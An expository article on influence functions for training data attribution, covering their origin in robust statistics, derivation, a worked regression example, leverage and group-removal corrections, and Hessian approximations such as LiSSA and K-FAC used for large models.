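# Influence functions for interpreting neural network predictions, and how far they can be trusted

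## What attribution methods try to explain

In machine learning, an influence function estimates how a trained model's prediction would change if one of its training examples were given slightly less weight or removed. It is one method of training data attribution, which scores training examples by their effect on a model's behaviour. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find observations that distort a fitted line. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks. Engineers use it to trace errors to bad data, and scientists use it to check whether a network relies on a physically meaningful quantity.

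The estimate takes much less computation than the experiment it replaces, deleting the example and retraining the model. But it may be inaccurate, because the formula rests on assumptions that hold for simple statistical models and fail for most neural networks. Researchers disagree about how much this affects its accuracy.

### Training, in one picture

A training example $z$ is a pair: an input $x$, such as a photograph, and the desired output $y$, such as the label "fish". A network turns the input into a prediction by a long chain of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that chain are its parameters, written together as $\theta$. A loss function $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on one example, and training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ examples small:

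$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta).$$

The simplest case is a model with one parameter, the slope of a straight line through the origin, fitted to a set of points. A plot of the average loss against the slope is shaped like a bowl, with the best slope at the bottom. The gradient is the steepness of the bowl at the current slope, and it shows which way is downhill. The training algorithm takes many small steps downhill until the gradient is zero. The Hessian is the second derivative of the loss, which measures how sharply the bowl curves.

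Removing one training example tilts the loss surface slightly, and the surface's curvature affects how far its minimum moves. The minimum barely moves if the surface around it is narrow and steep, but the same tilt can move it a long way if the surface is wide and shallow.

With millions of parameters, the bowl can't be drawn, but the same terms apply. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and the Hessian is a square table of curvatures, one entry per pair of parameters. At a local minimum, no small step lowers the loss, though there may be a lower point elsewhere. The loss in linear regression normally forms a single bowl with one lowest point, a shape called strictly convex. A neural network's loss has many hollows and long flat stretches, and training often stops before it reaches the bottom of a hollow. One small network that Koh and Liang tested had still not converged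 after 500,000 training steps.

### Two questions about one prediction

When a network labels a new photograph "fish", training data attribution methods try to identify which training photographs led to that label, while feature attribution methods try to identify which parts of the new photograph did. A "feature" is a part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a measured quantity.

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare methods that score input features, training examples and a network's internal components, and argue that they share most of their techniques. Researchers can measure how a prediction changes when they cover a patch of pixels with a grey square, or when they remove a training example and retrain the network. In both cases, they have looked for shortcuts that use gradients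 or linear approximations.

Feature attribution describes how a trained model, with its parameters fixed, processes one input, whereas data attribution asks how the model would have differed if it had been trained on slightly different data. For example, a heat map over a photograph of a fish may show that the network depends on the fish's stripes, but not where that dependence came from. A list of influential training photographs points to the source, but a person still has to work out what those photographs have in common.

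### The leave-one-out effect

Data attribution starts from a query: the test example or output whose causes someone wants to find in the training data. Let $\hat\theta_{-z}$ stand for the parameters that training would give without example $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on the query $q$ is the actual change in loss,

$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\hat\theta).$$

A training example $z$ is helpful if removing it raises the loss on the query, and harmful if removing it lowers the loss. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), also calls these examples proponents and opponents, respectively.

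In the extreme case, a regression has one point at $x=5$, $y=1.2$, and all the others follow the line $y=2x$. The line fitted to all the points is nearly perpendicular to the true one and predicts every training point poorly. Removing that one point restores the correct fit.

A training example can harm a prediction even when it has the same label as the query. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and picked a 7 as the query. Many of the harmful training images were also 7s. They looked similar to the query, but differed from it in ways that made the model less confident that the query was a 7.

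This quantity is hard to measure. It takes one new training run per example, so the 55,000 digits in another of Koh and Liang's experiments would need 55,000 runs. The starting parameters and the order of the data are also usually random, so two runs on identical data can differ by more than removing one example would change the result. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines the target as an average over many runs, like the average effect of a treatment in a medical trial. Examples can also substitute for one another. If a photograph appears twice in the training set, deleting one copy may change almost nothing, although deleting both would matter. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

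### From outliers to neural networks

The mathematics of influence functions comes from robust statistics, the study of methods whose results are not easily distorted by a few bad observations. The numbers 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 have a mean of 5 and a median of 5. Adding a sixth number, 1,000, raises the mean to about 171 but the median only to 5.5. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, generalized this difference by studying the first derivative of an estimator (any recipe that turns data into a number, such as the mean) with respect to a small contamination of the data. As the stray value gets more extreme, this derivative grows without limit for the mean but stays bounded for the median.

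In 1977, R. Dennis Cook proposed a measure of how far a fitted regression moves when the analyst deletes one observation, and he and Sanford Weisberg developed the approach over the following years. Louis Jaeckel had published a similar idea in 1972. These problems were small by present standards, and one of Cook and Weisberg's datasets had 24 observations and 10 parameters. Cook (1986) granted that Hampel's curve had helped in the design of robust estimators, but thought it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" in diagnosing single observations, because it refers to the true distribution behind the data.

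Machine learning made little use of influence functions until 2017. Koh and Liang attributed this to the computation needed for second derivatives and the requirement that the loss be smooth and convex. They proposed a way to reduce the computation, and their experiments suggested that the estimates stay useful when the loss doesn't meet this requirement. Most later work on reliability has examined whether they do.

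### Measures of agreement

Researchers check an influence function by comparing its estimated effects with the actual effects after retraining. The Pearson correlation, usually written $R$ or $r$, measures how closely the pairs of estimated and actual effects follow a straight line. It is 1 when they lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. Koh and Liang obtained a correlation of 0.86 for a small image network, over the 100 training examples with the largest estimated influence.

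That is a high figure, but a Pearson correlation ignores scale, so a method that overstates every effect tenfold still scores 1. A few extreme points can also dominate it. The Spearman rank correlation avoids the problem of extreme points by replacing each number with its rank before correlating. It is 1 whenever the items are in the same order in both columns.

Rank correlation is the basis of the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed as a common yardstick. It tests predictions about many examples at a time, in these steps:

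1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each containing the same fraction of it.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. For each subset, predict that output by adding up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it: $g(S_j)=\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i$.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the recorded outputs and the predicted ones, and average over many queries.

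Suppose a training set has three examples, A, B and C, with scores 3, 1 and −2, and the output is the network's confidence in the correct label. Adding the scores gives predicted values of 4, 1 and −1 for the subsets AB, AC and BC. If retraining on these subsets gives confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the method has correctly ranked AB first but swapped AC and BC, and the rank correlation is 0.5.

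Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models give a stable enough estimate. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes a version that trains several models on each subset to average out randomness in training. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out, adding up scores assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. But a group of examples can have an effect that none of its members has alone, so a low LDS may mean either that the scores are bad or that no set of additive scores would have done well. A single wildly wrong score can also spoil the result for an otherwise sound method, because it enters the sum for every subset that contains the example.

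### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model that predicts well may satisfy an engineer, but a scientist usually wants to know what the predictions depend on, and accuracy is a poor guide to that. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) retells the standard cautionary tale of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts was satisfied. Then Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans failed, because he had been responding to the questioner's posture. A century later, researchers found an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag.

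Models can learn such shortcuts wherever the data contain an accidental correlation with the answer. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a classifier that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent stretches of speech recordings. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, showed that a model can guess from a molecule's structure which of 1,815 chemists published it, with the right name among its top five guesses 60% of the time. Because chemists have favourite targets, a second model given only those guesses and the name of a protein could predict whether the molecule would act on the protein about as well as a simple model given the structure itself. A model that relies on a shortcut can be accurate on average and yet, as *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes, do no better than random guessing where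 the shortcut is missing.

In physics the failure can be harder to see, because the data may contain no copyright tag or other obvious accident. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on new orbits. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws of gravity, three of which did not involve distance. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to design choices. A network given only a planet's last two positions encoded Newton's forces almost exactly, while one given a hundred encoded the shape of the ellipse instead. The network given a hundred positions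 made better predictions, so choosing by accuracy would have favored the network that encoded the ellipse over the one that encoded the forces.

Data attribution could distinguish models that make the same prediction but rely on their training data differently. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers of dog and fish photographs, using a test image of a fish that both classified correctly. The first was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which they applied directly to the pixels. Training images of fish with pixels similar to the test image's were mostly helpful to its prediction, while images of dogs were mostly harmful. Images with very different pixels had little influence. For the second classifier, a deep network called Inception v3, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs. The conclusion that the two models used their training data quite differently depends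 on the accuracy of the influence estimates.

### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical analysis can show exactly what an influence function computes under stated assumptions about the loss and the training, but not how badly a particular network violates those assumptions. To find that out, researchers delete training data, retrain the network, and compare the actual effect with the estimate. Retraining takes so much computation that most of these experiments use small models or test only a modest number of deletions.

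Another way to test an attribution method is to plant a known cause, such as wrong labels, and see whether the method finds it. *Under the Influence* (2026) takes a similar approach, isolating properties that influence functions should recover and testing whether they do. Feature attribution methods can be tested in the same way, using inputs in which only certain parts matter. Success shows that a method can find the kind of cause that was planted, though Park and colleagues warn that scores on tasks like spotting mislabelled data depend heavily on the details of the task.

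In physics case studies where theory already identifies the quantity that separates two phases of matter, a physicist can check whether the influential examples line up with it. A match makes it more plausible that the network uses that quantity, but does not prove that deleting those examples would change the prediction as estimated. Reading the most influential documents for a language model's output provides even weaker evidence. It can suggest what sort of text matters and expose absurd results, but Park and colleagues call manual inspection "often subjective and unreliable", since two images may look alike without either having affected how the model treats the other.

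Stability tests change something that should not matter, such as the random seed, and check whether the ranking of training examples stays much the same. They work best for catching failures. A ranking that changes substantially with every seed cannot reliably explain any one prediction, but a method could pass by returning the same wrong list every time.

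## The influence function formula and a worked example

Measuring a leave-one-out effect takes a second training run. An influence function instead estimates the effect using a derivative, calculated at the parameters the first run produced. The derivative is the rate at which the best parameters change when one example's weight in the training loss is reduced slightly. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant until the weight reaches zero.

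### Deriving the formula

Write $J(\theta)$ for the average loss over all $n$ training examples, and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters at its minimum.

1. Down-weight the example $z$ by subtracting a small multiple $\epsilon$ of its loss:
$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\,\big[J(\theta)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)\big].$$
At $\epsilon=0$ nothing has changed. Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so $\epsilon=1/n$ removes $z$ completely.

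2. At a minimum the gradient is zero:
$$\nabla J(\hat\theta_\epsilon)-\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

3. This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero. After rearranging,
$$\big[\nabla^2J(\hat\theta_\epsilon)-\epsilon\,\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)\big]\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon).$$

4. Set $\epsilon=0$, so that the second term in the brackets disappears, and write $H$ for the Hessian $\nabla^2J(\hat\theta)$. Solving for the rate of change gives
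$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

5. Multiply this rate by $1/n$ to estimate the effect of full removal:
$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

6. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the parameters:
$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

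A positive result marks $z$ as helpful to the query, and a negative one as harmful. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) uses this down-weighting convention. Koh and Liang instead add weight to the example, so their formula has a minus sign, and removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$.

The training example's gradient is large when the model fits that example badly, which gives outliers more influence. The inverse Hessian makes the parameters move further in directions that raise the loss on the other examples only a little. Koh and Liang checked that both parts matter by leaving out each in turn when computing influence for a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. When they ignored how badly the model fitted each training image, they overestimated the influence of many images. When they left out the inverse Hessian,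 even the harmful 7s appeared helpful to a query that was a 7, because pixel brightness is never negative and any two images therefore overlap.

### What the derivation assumes

The training loss must have a unique minimum, because otherwise "the parameters without $z$" could mean several different models. The Hessian must exist, and it must be invertible because the formula divides by the curvature, which is zero in any direction where the loss is flat. Training must also have converged, since step 2 sets the gradient to zero. If training stopped early, some of the difference between the old and the retrained model would come from the extra training.

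Bae and colleagues assume that the down-weighted loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive number everywhere. This ensures a unique minimum and an invertible Hessian. By the implicit function theorem, the best parameters then move smoothly as $\epsilon$ grows from zero.

The last assumption is that the change is small, because the formula uses the rate of change at $\epsilon=0$ to extrapolate to $1/n$. Neural networks usually violate the other assumptions as well, and for large networks researchers can only approximate the inverse Hessian. Fitting a straight line to three points violates only the assumption that the change is small, so this example shows how much error that violation causes by itself.

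### Three points and a line

We fit the model $y=\theta x$ to the training examples $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,6)$, using half the squared error, $L=\tfrac12(y-\theta x)^2$, as the loss. The slope that minimizes the total loss is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$, which is $23/14$, or about 1.643. The first two points lie on the line $y=x$, and the third raises the slope above 1.

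To estimate the effect of removing $(3,6)$, start with its gradient, $-x(y-\theta x)$. The fitted line predicts 4.929 at $x=3$, which is 1.071 too low, so the gradient is $-3\times1.071=-3.214$. The Hessian is the average of $x^2$, or $14/3$. The formula gives

$$\frac13\times\frac{3}{14}\times(-3.214)=-0.230.$$

Refitting the line to the two remaining points gives a slope of exactly 1, a change of $-0.643$. The formula's estimate has the right sign but is only a little over a third as large.

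For the query $(1,1)$, the gradient of the loss is $\theta-1=0.643$, so the predicted change in loss is $0.643\times(-0.230)=-0.148$. The loss actually falls from 0.207 to zero, a change of $-0.207$. By either figure, the third point is harmful to this query.

The same calculation for each example gives:

| Example removed | Leverage | Predicted change in slope | Actual change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
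| (1, 1) | 0.071 | +0.046 | +0.049 |
| (2, 2) | 0.286 | +0.184 | +0.257 |
| (3, 6) | 0.643 | −0.230 | −0.643 |

Leverage is the share of the curvature that comes from one example. In this model it is $h_i=x_i^2/\sum_j x_j^2$, so the third point's leverage is $9/14$. (The size of the actual change in slope is also $9/14$, but this is a coincidence.) In every row, the actual change is the predicted change multiplied by $1/(1-h_i)$.

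The missing factor comes from the term that disappeared in step 4. Removing an example takes away both its gradient and its contribution to the Hessian. The squares of the three inputs sum to 14, and the third point contributes 9, so removing it leaves 5. The formula divides the gradient of $-3.214$ by 14, whereas refitting in effect divides it by 5.

The error can also distort comparisons between examples, because each example has its own leverage. The formula gives $(3,6)$ only slightly more influence than $(2,2)$, but the actual effect of $(3,6)$ is two and a half times as large. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for this reason, the formula can fail to identify the single most influential example even in linear regression, although researchers had widely accepted influence functions as accurate for linear models. The formula is least reliable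 for outliers with high leverage, which are often the examples an analyst is looking for.

The estimated change in the query's loss is 71% of the true change, while the estimated change in slope is 36% of its true value. The loss estimate is closer because two errors partly cancel. The estimated change in slope is too small, but step 6 exaggerates its effect by treating the query's loss as a straight line, when the loss flattens out as the slope approaches 1. Correcting only the change in slope would make the loss estimate worse, giving $-0.413$, twice the true value. *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) avoids both errors by correcting the parameter change for leverage and then evaluating the query's loss at the new parameters. In this example, that gives exactly the true value, $-0.207$.

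### When leverage matters

In ordinary linear regression, the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 10 parameters and 10,000 examples, the average is 0.001, and the correction is negligible for a typical example. With nearly as many parameters as examples, the average is close to 1.

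Zou and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability, on simulated data with twice as many parameters as examples. They included a penalty on large parameters (regularization), which lowers leverage. They compared the estimated and actual rankings of the training examples by Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation based on how many pairs are in the right order. With a weak penalty, the average leverage was about 0.69, and the ordinary formula scored 0.88 while the corrected one scored about 1.00. The ordinary formula therefore put most pairs in the right order, even though it understated the effects by about two thirds. With a penalty a thousand times stronger, the average leverage fell to about 0.05 and both formulas ranked the examples perfectly.

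### Rescaled influence functions

Keeping the term that step 4 drops leads to a more accurate estimate, the Newton step. It uses the curvature of the remaining data:

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n\Big(H-\frac1n\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\Big)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

For squared error, the loss is exactly quadratic, so a single Newton step reaches the minimum. For other losses, a small error remains because the curvature changes as the parameters move. The Newton step takes more computation than an influence function because it requires a new inverse Hessian for every new set of removed examples, while an influence function reuses the same one.

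Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed a compromise. They take the Newton step for each example alone and, for a group, add up the results. In logistic regression this amounts to multiplying each ordinary influence estimate by $1/(1-h_i)$, with

$$h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top(nH)^{-1}x_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to one of the two classes. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest when the model is undecided. The correction needs no further inversion, so it adds little to the cost.

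They tested the method on five datasets of photographs, emails and sounds. For each, they trained a logistic regression, removed groups of between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, and retrained. The rescaled estimates nearly always matched the actual effects closely, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. On photographs of cats and dogs, the ordinary estimates ranked the groups in the wrong order. The rescaled version was less accurate on the sound recordings. All the tests used logistic regression, so they don't show how well the method would work for a deep network trained from start to finish.

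### Why removing a group is harder

The influence function estimate for a group of examples is the sum of the estimates for its members, but the group's actual effect generally isn't the sum of its members' actual effects. Correcting each example for its own leverage doesn't resolve this mismatch.

Suppose the training set above contains the point $(3,6)$ twice. Removing one copy lowers the slope by 0.140, because the other copy still holds the line up. Removing both lowers it by 0.783, which is 5.6 times as much. The ordinary influence functions add up to a drop of only 0.170, and the rescaled ones to 0.280. Hu and colleagues show that in linear regression, removing all $c$ copies of an example with leverage $h$ has

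$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one copy. The ratio has no upper limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. They call this amplification, and expect it for clusters of similar examples as well as exact copies.

Examples that differ can interact too. In the original three-point dataset, removing $(2,2)$ alone raises the slope by 0.257, because that point partly offsets the outlier $(3,6)$. Once $(3,6)$ is gone, removing $(2,2)$ changes nothing, because the two remaining points lie on the same line through the origin. Removing both therefore changes the slope by $-0.643$, while the ordinary estimates add up to $-0.046$ and the rescaled ones to $-0.386$. Hu and colleagues also describe cancellation, where removing two examples has a smaller effect than removing one of them.

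For squared error, the exact change from removing a set $S$ is

$$\hat\theta_{-S}-\hat\theta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X_S^\top\,(I-M_S)^{-1}(X_S\hat\theta-y_S).$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs of all the training examples, $X_S$ and $y_S$ hold the inputs and outputs of the removed ones, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of $M_S$ are the leverages of the removed examples, and the off-diagonal entries are their cross-leverages, which measure how much those examples overlap. An influence function omits $M_S$, and a rescaled one keeps only the diagonal, which leaves out the overlaps.

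Influence functions have often been more accurate for real groups than these examples suggest. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups from each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Most groups consisted of examples that were similar in some way, so that removing them would change the model substantially. The estimated and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the estimates were usually too small. But the same researchers also constructed artificial data on which influence functions and Newton steps gave opposite signs, so the agreement isn't guaranteed. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that the ranking is preserved when most examples have similar leverage, because the formula then shrinks every estimate by a similar factor. By the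 same reasoning, the ranking should fail when some groups have much higher leverage than others, as seems to be the case with their cat and dog photographs.

A later analysis by the same pair, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, shows how the errors grow. They studied logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, in the case where $n$ is much larger than the squares of both the number of parameters $d$ and the number of removed examples $k$. When $k$ random examples are removed, the Newton step's typical error grows like $kd/n^2$. The gap between the Newton step and the influence function grows like

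$$\frac{k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{n^2}.$$

For a single example, the influence function's error is about $\sqrt d$ times the Newton step's, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 parameters, it would be around ten times as large.

They also found that large random removals need a second correction. Removing a random fifth of the data takes away about a fifth of the total curvature, but each rescaled estimate is calculated as if all the other examples were still there. Multiplying the sum of these estimates by $n/(n-k)$, or 1.25 here, makes it about as accurate as a Newton step and keeps it additive.

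### The influence of a training pixel

Koh and Liang extended the formula from removing a training example to editing it. Suppose $z=(x,y)$ is a labelled photograph and $z_\delta=(x+\delta,y)$ is the same photograph with slightly different pixels. Replacing one with the other is the same as removing $z$ and adding $z_\delta$, so the parameter change is approximately

$$-\frac1n H^{-1}\big[\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta,\hat\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big].$$

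For a small edit, the difference in brackets is $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\,\delta$, where $\nabla_x$ means the derivative with respect to each pixel. By the chain rule, the query's loss then changes at the rate

$$-\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta),$$

which is a list of numbers, one per pixel of the training photograph.

In the three-point example, we can treat the training point $(3,6)$ as a photograph with a single pixel, whose value is 3. The formula gives a rate of $-0.177$ for the query $(1,1)$, so raising the pixel to 3.1 should lower the query's loss by about 0.018. Refitting the model lowers it by 0.017. This estimate is much closer than the estimate for removing the point, because the point stays in the training set and the curvature hardly changes.

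Koh and Liang used these rates to attack a classifier of dogs and fish. They changed a training photograph in small steps, each in the direction that would most increase the loss on a chosen test image, and retrained the model after every step. The changes were too small to alter the photograph when stored with the usual 8 bits per colour. Editing one of the 1,800 training photographs per test image flipped the prediction for 335 of 591 correctly classified test images. Editing ten per test image flipped all but one. Because they retrained the model each time, the result is direct evidence that the rates gave a useful direction for the edits.

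The same numbers can explain a prediction. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, draw them as heat maps over training images, using a simpler influence score that compares gradients without a Hessian. For one training photograph of a person and a dog, the heat map highlighted the person when the query was labelled "person" and the dog when it was labelled "dog". Koh and Liang's 2017 paper mentions identifying the features of a training example that are most responsible for a prediction, although Bacha and George write that Koh and Liang did not recognize this use. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) applies the idea to text, where it can reveal a misleading pattern in the training data even if the query doesn't contain that pattern, which a heat map over the query alone could not do.

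### Dogs and fish

Koh and Liang compared two dog-versus-fish classifiers, using 900 training photographs of each animal. One was Inception v3, pretrained on a large collection of photographs. They froze all its layers except the last, so training was equivalent to logistic regression on the features from the frozen layers. Logistic regression satisfies the convexity assumption, which training the whole network would have violated.

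The other classifier was a support vector machine with a kernel, a similarity score that falls as the difference between two images' pixel values grows. The classifier's usual loss has a sharp corner, where no second derivative exists, so a smooth curve replaced the loss in the influence calculation.

The kernel classifier relied on similar pixels and behaved roughly like a vote among the training images nearest the query, a photograph of a clownfish. Pixel distance was much less predictive of influence for Inception, which was helped by some dog images as well as fish. Koh and Liang looked at the two most helpful images for each model and concluded that Inception had picked up the distinctive features of clownfish, while the kernel classifier had matched images superficially. That conclusion is based on four photographs for one query, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for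 the pattern across all 1,800 training images.

High leverage is also a concern, because Inception describes each photograph by 2,048 features, more than there are training examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested logistic regression on the same data and found that ordinary influence functions were accurate only with strong regularization. Dividing a score by $1-h_i$ never changes its sign, so the correction would not reclassify a helpful photograph as harmful, but it could change which photographs rank as most helpful.

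## How influence is computed in large networks

The influence formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, a table with one row and one column per parameter. One of Koh and Liang's digit classifiers had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had 61 million entries and would fit in a laptop's memory. For a network with a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries and would take up four million terabytes at four bytes per entry. Computing the Hessian from $n$ training examples takes on the order of $np^2$ operations, where $p$ is the number of parameters, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$, or $10^{27}$ for the billion-parameter network.

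The inverse itself isn't needed, however. The formula only uses its product with the query's gradient,

$$s=H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta),$$

which is a list of just $p$ numbers. Once $s$ is known, the influence of any training example is $\frac1n\,s^\top\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. This takes one difficult calculation per query, and then one gradient and one dot product per training example.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

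The product of the Hessian with a vector $v$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$:

$$Hv=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\nabla J(\theta+rv)-\nabla J(\theta)}{r}.$$

A 1994 algorithm by Barak Pearlmutter computes the product of the Hessian and a vector exactly, and takes about as long as computing a gradient. Koh and Liang used it in two ways to find $s$.

Conjugate gradients, the older technique, finds $s$ by minimizing $\tfrac12t^\top Ht-t^\top\nabla L(q)$ over vectors $t$. The gradient of this expression is $Ht-\nabla L(q)$, which is zero exactly when $t=s$. Each iteration requires one Hessian-vector product over the whole training set. The exact answer takes up to $p$ iterations, but a good approximation usually needs far fewer. The method assumes that the curvature is positive in every direction.

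LiSSA (the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) avoids going through all the data at each step. It relies on a series that turns division into repeated multiplication. For a number $h$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac1h=1+(1-h)+(1-h)^2+\dots$$

With $h=0.5$, the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. The same series works for matrices. Starting from $r_0=v$, the algorithm repeats

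$$r_j=v+(I-\alpha\tilde H_j)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian of a few randomly chosen examples and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor small enough for the series to converge. After many steps, $\alpha r_j$ is close to $H^{-1}v$. Koh and Liang averaged 10 repeats of 5,000 steps, with one training example per step. That is fewer Hessian-vector products than the 55,000 examples in the training set, and the influence estimates were still accurate for a simple classifier.

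Stopping the series early leaves an error, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* derives a bound on it. The error shrinks geometrically, at a rate that depends on the curvature. In a direction where the scaled curvature is 0.001, each step removes only a thousandth of the remaining error, so 37% is left after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. The inverse Hessian amplifies these flat directions most. The random choice of examples also adds noise, and the whole calculation has to start again for each query.

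### Damping and the Gauss–Newton substitute

A network that has not reached a minimum can have negative curvature in some directions, and then neither method is guaranteed to work. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. Koh and Liang used $\lambda=0.01$ for their small image network.

Damping changes the influence estimate most in directions where the loss is flattest. With damping of 0.01, the formula divides by 1.01 instead of 1 in a direction with curvature 1, which barely changes that direction's contribution. Where the curvature is 0.001, it divides by 0.011, so the contribution becomes 11 times smaller. More damping makes LiSSA converge faster but shrinks the contributions of more of the flat directions.

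Most recent methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters. For a network with one parameter and output $f(\theta)$, the second derivative of the loss is

$$\ell''(f)\,f'(\theta)^2+\ell'(f)\,f''(\theta).$$

The Gauss–Newton version keeps the first term and drops the second. The first term is never negative for the usual losses, because they are convex in the output. For example, if $f=\theta^2$, the target is 4 and the loss is half the squared error, then at $\theta=1$ the two terms are 4 and −6, so the Hessian is −2 but the Gauss–Newton value is 4. The dropped term is small when the model fits the data well, because $\ell'(f)$ is then close to zero.

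With both changes, $s$ becomes $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(q)$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix. It always exists, but it now gives a first-order estimate of the proximal Bregman response instead of the effect of full retraining. This response is the change in the parameters when one example is given less weight and a penalty keeps the parameters and the model's other predictions close to their original values.

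### Kronecker-factored curvature

LiSSA is hard to use on language models mainly because each query takes so much computation. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation of $G$ that is easy to invert and can be reused for every query. This let them compute influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest network in earlier work had 300 million.

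The approximation is called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). Consider a layer that turns $M$ inputs into $P$ outputs using a table of $MP$ weights. For one example, the gradient of each weight is the product of two numbers: the input $a$ on one side of the weight and the gradient $g$ of the output on the other. K-FAC makes two simplifying assumptions:

1. Weights in different layers don't interact, so $G$ splits into one block per layer.
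2. The inputs to a layer are statistically independent of its output gradients. The block for that layer then factors into $A\otimes S$, where $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ and $S$ is the average of $gg^\top$. The symbol $\otimes$, the Kronecker product, means that each entry of $A$ multiplies a full copy of $S$.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has $10^{12}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ have a million each. The inverse of the block is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so the computer only has to invert the two small matrices, once per model. Multiplying the inverse block by this layer's part of the query's gradient, arranged as a matrix $V$, gives $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

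The second assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and two examples have $(a,g)=(1,3)$ and $(3,1)$. The true average of $a^2g^2$ is 9, but K-FAC multiplies the averages of $a^2$ and $g^2$, which are both 5, and gives 25. For the pairs $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$, K-FAC also gives 25, but the true average is 41.

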